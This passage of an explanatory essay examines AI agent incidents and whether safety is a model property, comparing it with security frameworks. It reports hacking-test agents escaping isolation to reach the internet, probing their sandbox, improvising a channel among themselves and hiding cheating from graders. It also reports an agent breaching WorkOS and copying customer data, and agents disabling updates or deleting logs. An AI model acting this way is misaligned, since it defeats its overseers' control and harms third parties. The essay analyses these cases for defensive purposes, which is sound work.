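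At the start, no part was compromised and needed replacing, but the firm running the test can instead imagine that the controls had worked as intended. An environment that actually isolated the agents would also have prevented the break-in. Fixing one weakness was not enough. OpenAI closed one way out on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concludes that organisations need several independent controls, so that one failure does not defeat them all.

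OpenAI's alignment findings concern why the agents kept looking for a way out. Training had sometimes rewarded models for answers they obtained by unintended means, which reinforced the habit. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved and that may have been impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through a channel they had improvised. Agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to probe their environment. Stronger isolation would contain this behavior but not change it, while better rewards and solvable tasks might make it less common.

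On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to activity that responders traced to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Activity that looks like an attack is easy to dismiss when it comes from a test of attacking skill. To recognise the problem, responders also had to know which conduct the test was meant to allow.

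The agents' conduct depended on the software and instructions around them. OpenAI later measured how often models compromise infrastructure during such tests and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and the remaining rate may still be unacceptable. But the result shows that an evaluator who tests a model in one set-up can greatly overestimate or underestimate how often it misbehaves in another.

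### The agent that reached WorkOS

In October 2026, an agent left a security researcher's test environment and entered an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in and access-control software. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says that the researcher was running tests with ARTEX, the offensive framework that also appears in Microsoft's report on stolen secrets, and had not intended any contact with the company. The agent first entered the tool on 25 October. On 30 October, it copied records in bulk, including customers' contact details and summaries of sales calls.

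WorkOS identifies four security gaps. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, which accepted a predictable credential meant for software development. Nothing limited the number of requests, and monitoring did not detect the activity before an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS accepts that the missing controls would have reduced the harm or prevented it.

A well-behaved agent would presumably also have prevented the attack on WorkOS, by staying within the test. The security failure is well documented, but whether there was also an alignment failure depends on what the researcher had told the agent about its limits. ARTEX's agents plan and carry out attacks towards a goal the operator sets. If nothing in the agent's inputs distinguished WorkOS from a practice target, an ideal agent might have attacked it too, and the fault would lie with the researcher's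 containment.

The agent's motives made little difference to WorkOS, because criminals and spies deliberately use the same software. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that one group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding the agents at important points. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that activity followed a break-in at nine of these organisations. A company cannot train other people's agents, so it has to protect its systems assuming that some of them will be hostile.

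### Is safety a property of the model?

These incidents bear on a debate about AI safety, a field that covers misalignment and other causes of accidental harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with few exceptions nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. An email that asks an employee to open an attachment before a deadline may be ordinary work or part of an attack. In an attack, the malicious content is in the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives, so the model could be sure of never helping with phishing only if it refused to write emails.

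This resembles the earlier argument from identical inputs and leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a similar conclusion, that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model, for example in email scanners. They don't claim that training is useless. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection.

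Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The Hugging Face incident supports this view. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, so they had enough information to recognise that the graders would reject it. Missing context therefore cannot fully explain the agents' conduct, and changing the model is a sensible response, although OpenAI's hundredfold difference confirms that context also matters.

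Kasneci and Kasneci go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and treat safety as emerging from the whole deployment. They point out that a measure can improve one part and weaken another. For example, letting a model search documents can make its answers more accurate while giving attackers a place to put instructions. This describes well how harm arises, but a firm still has to find out which part to change.

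### One field or two?

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues for separating the two fields by intent, so that safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attacks. In the paper's example, a sender whose message might be corrupted by random noise can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which the recipient recalculates to detect errors. An attacker who changes the text can also recalculate the checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues argue that clear terms help researchers, funders and regulators match the method to the risk, although they accept that a failure of either kind can cause the other.

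Intent is a less reliable guide to which defences are needed when agents are involved. No person intended the attack on Hugging Face, so it counts as a safety failure under this definition. But the agents searched for weaknesses much as a human attacker would, so a defence that works only against random errors, such as the checksum, would have been of little use against them.

Qi and colleagues define safety work as protecting the outside world from the system, and security work as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. By these definitions, the same events were a safety failure for OpenAI, whose agents did the harm, and a security failure for Hugging Face. Both descriptions are useful because the two companies had different things to repair.

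Qi and colleagues nevertheless want risk managers to consider safety and security together, because people tend to overlook one when a single word covers both. For example, US regulators already required medical device makers to manage risk, but in 2014 they had to issue further guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cyberattacks. Qi and colleagues also counted words in Meta's report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. A word count is crude evidence, but none of the five uses concerned the security of the AI system.

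There is also a practical reason to keep some security work separate from alignment work. Qi and colleagues recall that the US found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because details of its security could reveal weaknesses. Similarly, other firms could learn from published results on how often the accounts-payable assistant split payments in tests, but publishing the firm's table of attack routes could also help thieves. The firm can keep the two sets of records separate and still have the same people read both.

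### How official guidance divides the work

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Most of its ten entries concern attacks or misused access, such as hijacked goals, stolen credentials and poisoned memory. Another entry, cascading failures, can also occur without an attacker. Only the entry on rogue agents is mainly about misalignment, which it groups with concealment and self-directed action. A security team that uses the list will therefore consider misaligned agents as one risk among ten, but it will need other methods to measure how they behave.

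The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework covers AI in general, not just agents. Qi and colleagues explain that it refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety methods, and to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security.

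In joint guidance, six agencies including ASD's ACSC and the UK's NCSC advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security work. They sort the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The behaviour group includes what alignment researchers call specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a stated goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates because it was told to keep a system running without interruption.

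One of the agencies' scenarios shows how hard it is to sort risks this way. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the group authorised to order this. The agencies classify the case under behaviour. If the agent had access to the requester's identity, an ideal model would have refused, so either a better model or an honest employee would have prevented the harm. If it did not, the ideal model might have deleted the logs too, and the remedy is to withdraw the agent's permission to delete them.

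The guidance also divides the work by who can do it. Developers and vendors should test for specification gaming, train agents in simulated environments and include security limits in the goals they reward. Vendors and the organisations that use agents should model threats, restrict permissions, isolate risky agents and monitor what they do. The firm with the accounts-payable assistant cannot retrain the model, but it can remove the assistant's permission to edit the ledger. It can also repeat the alignment evaluation whenever the developer releases a new version.

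The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that can send $50,000 to any account does not qualify, and the $20,000 cap probably doesn't change that. The agencies also tell organisations to prioritise reviewing cases in which a control stops an agent or a person denies its request. If the firm still uses the assistant, this advice is especially relevant to the split payments. A security team might close such a case because the control worked, but someone at the firm should also find out why the assistant tried to make the payment.
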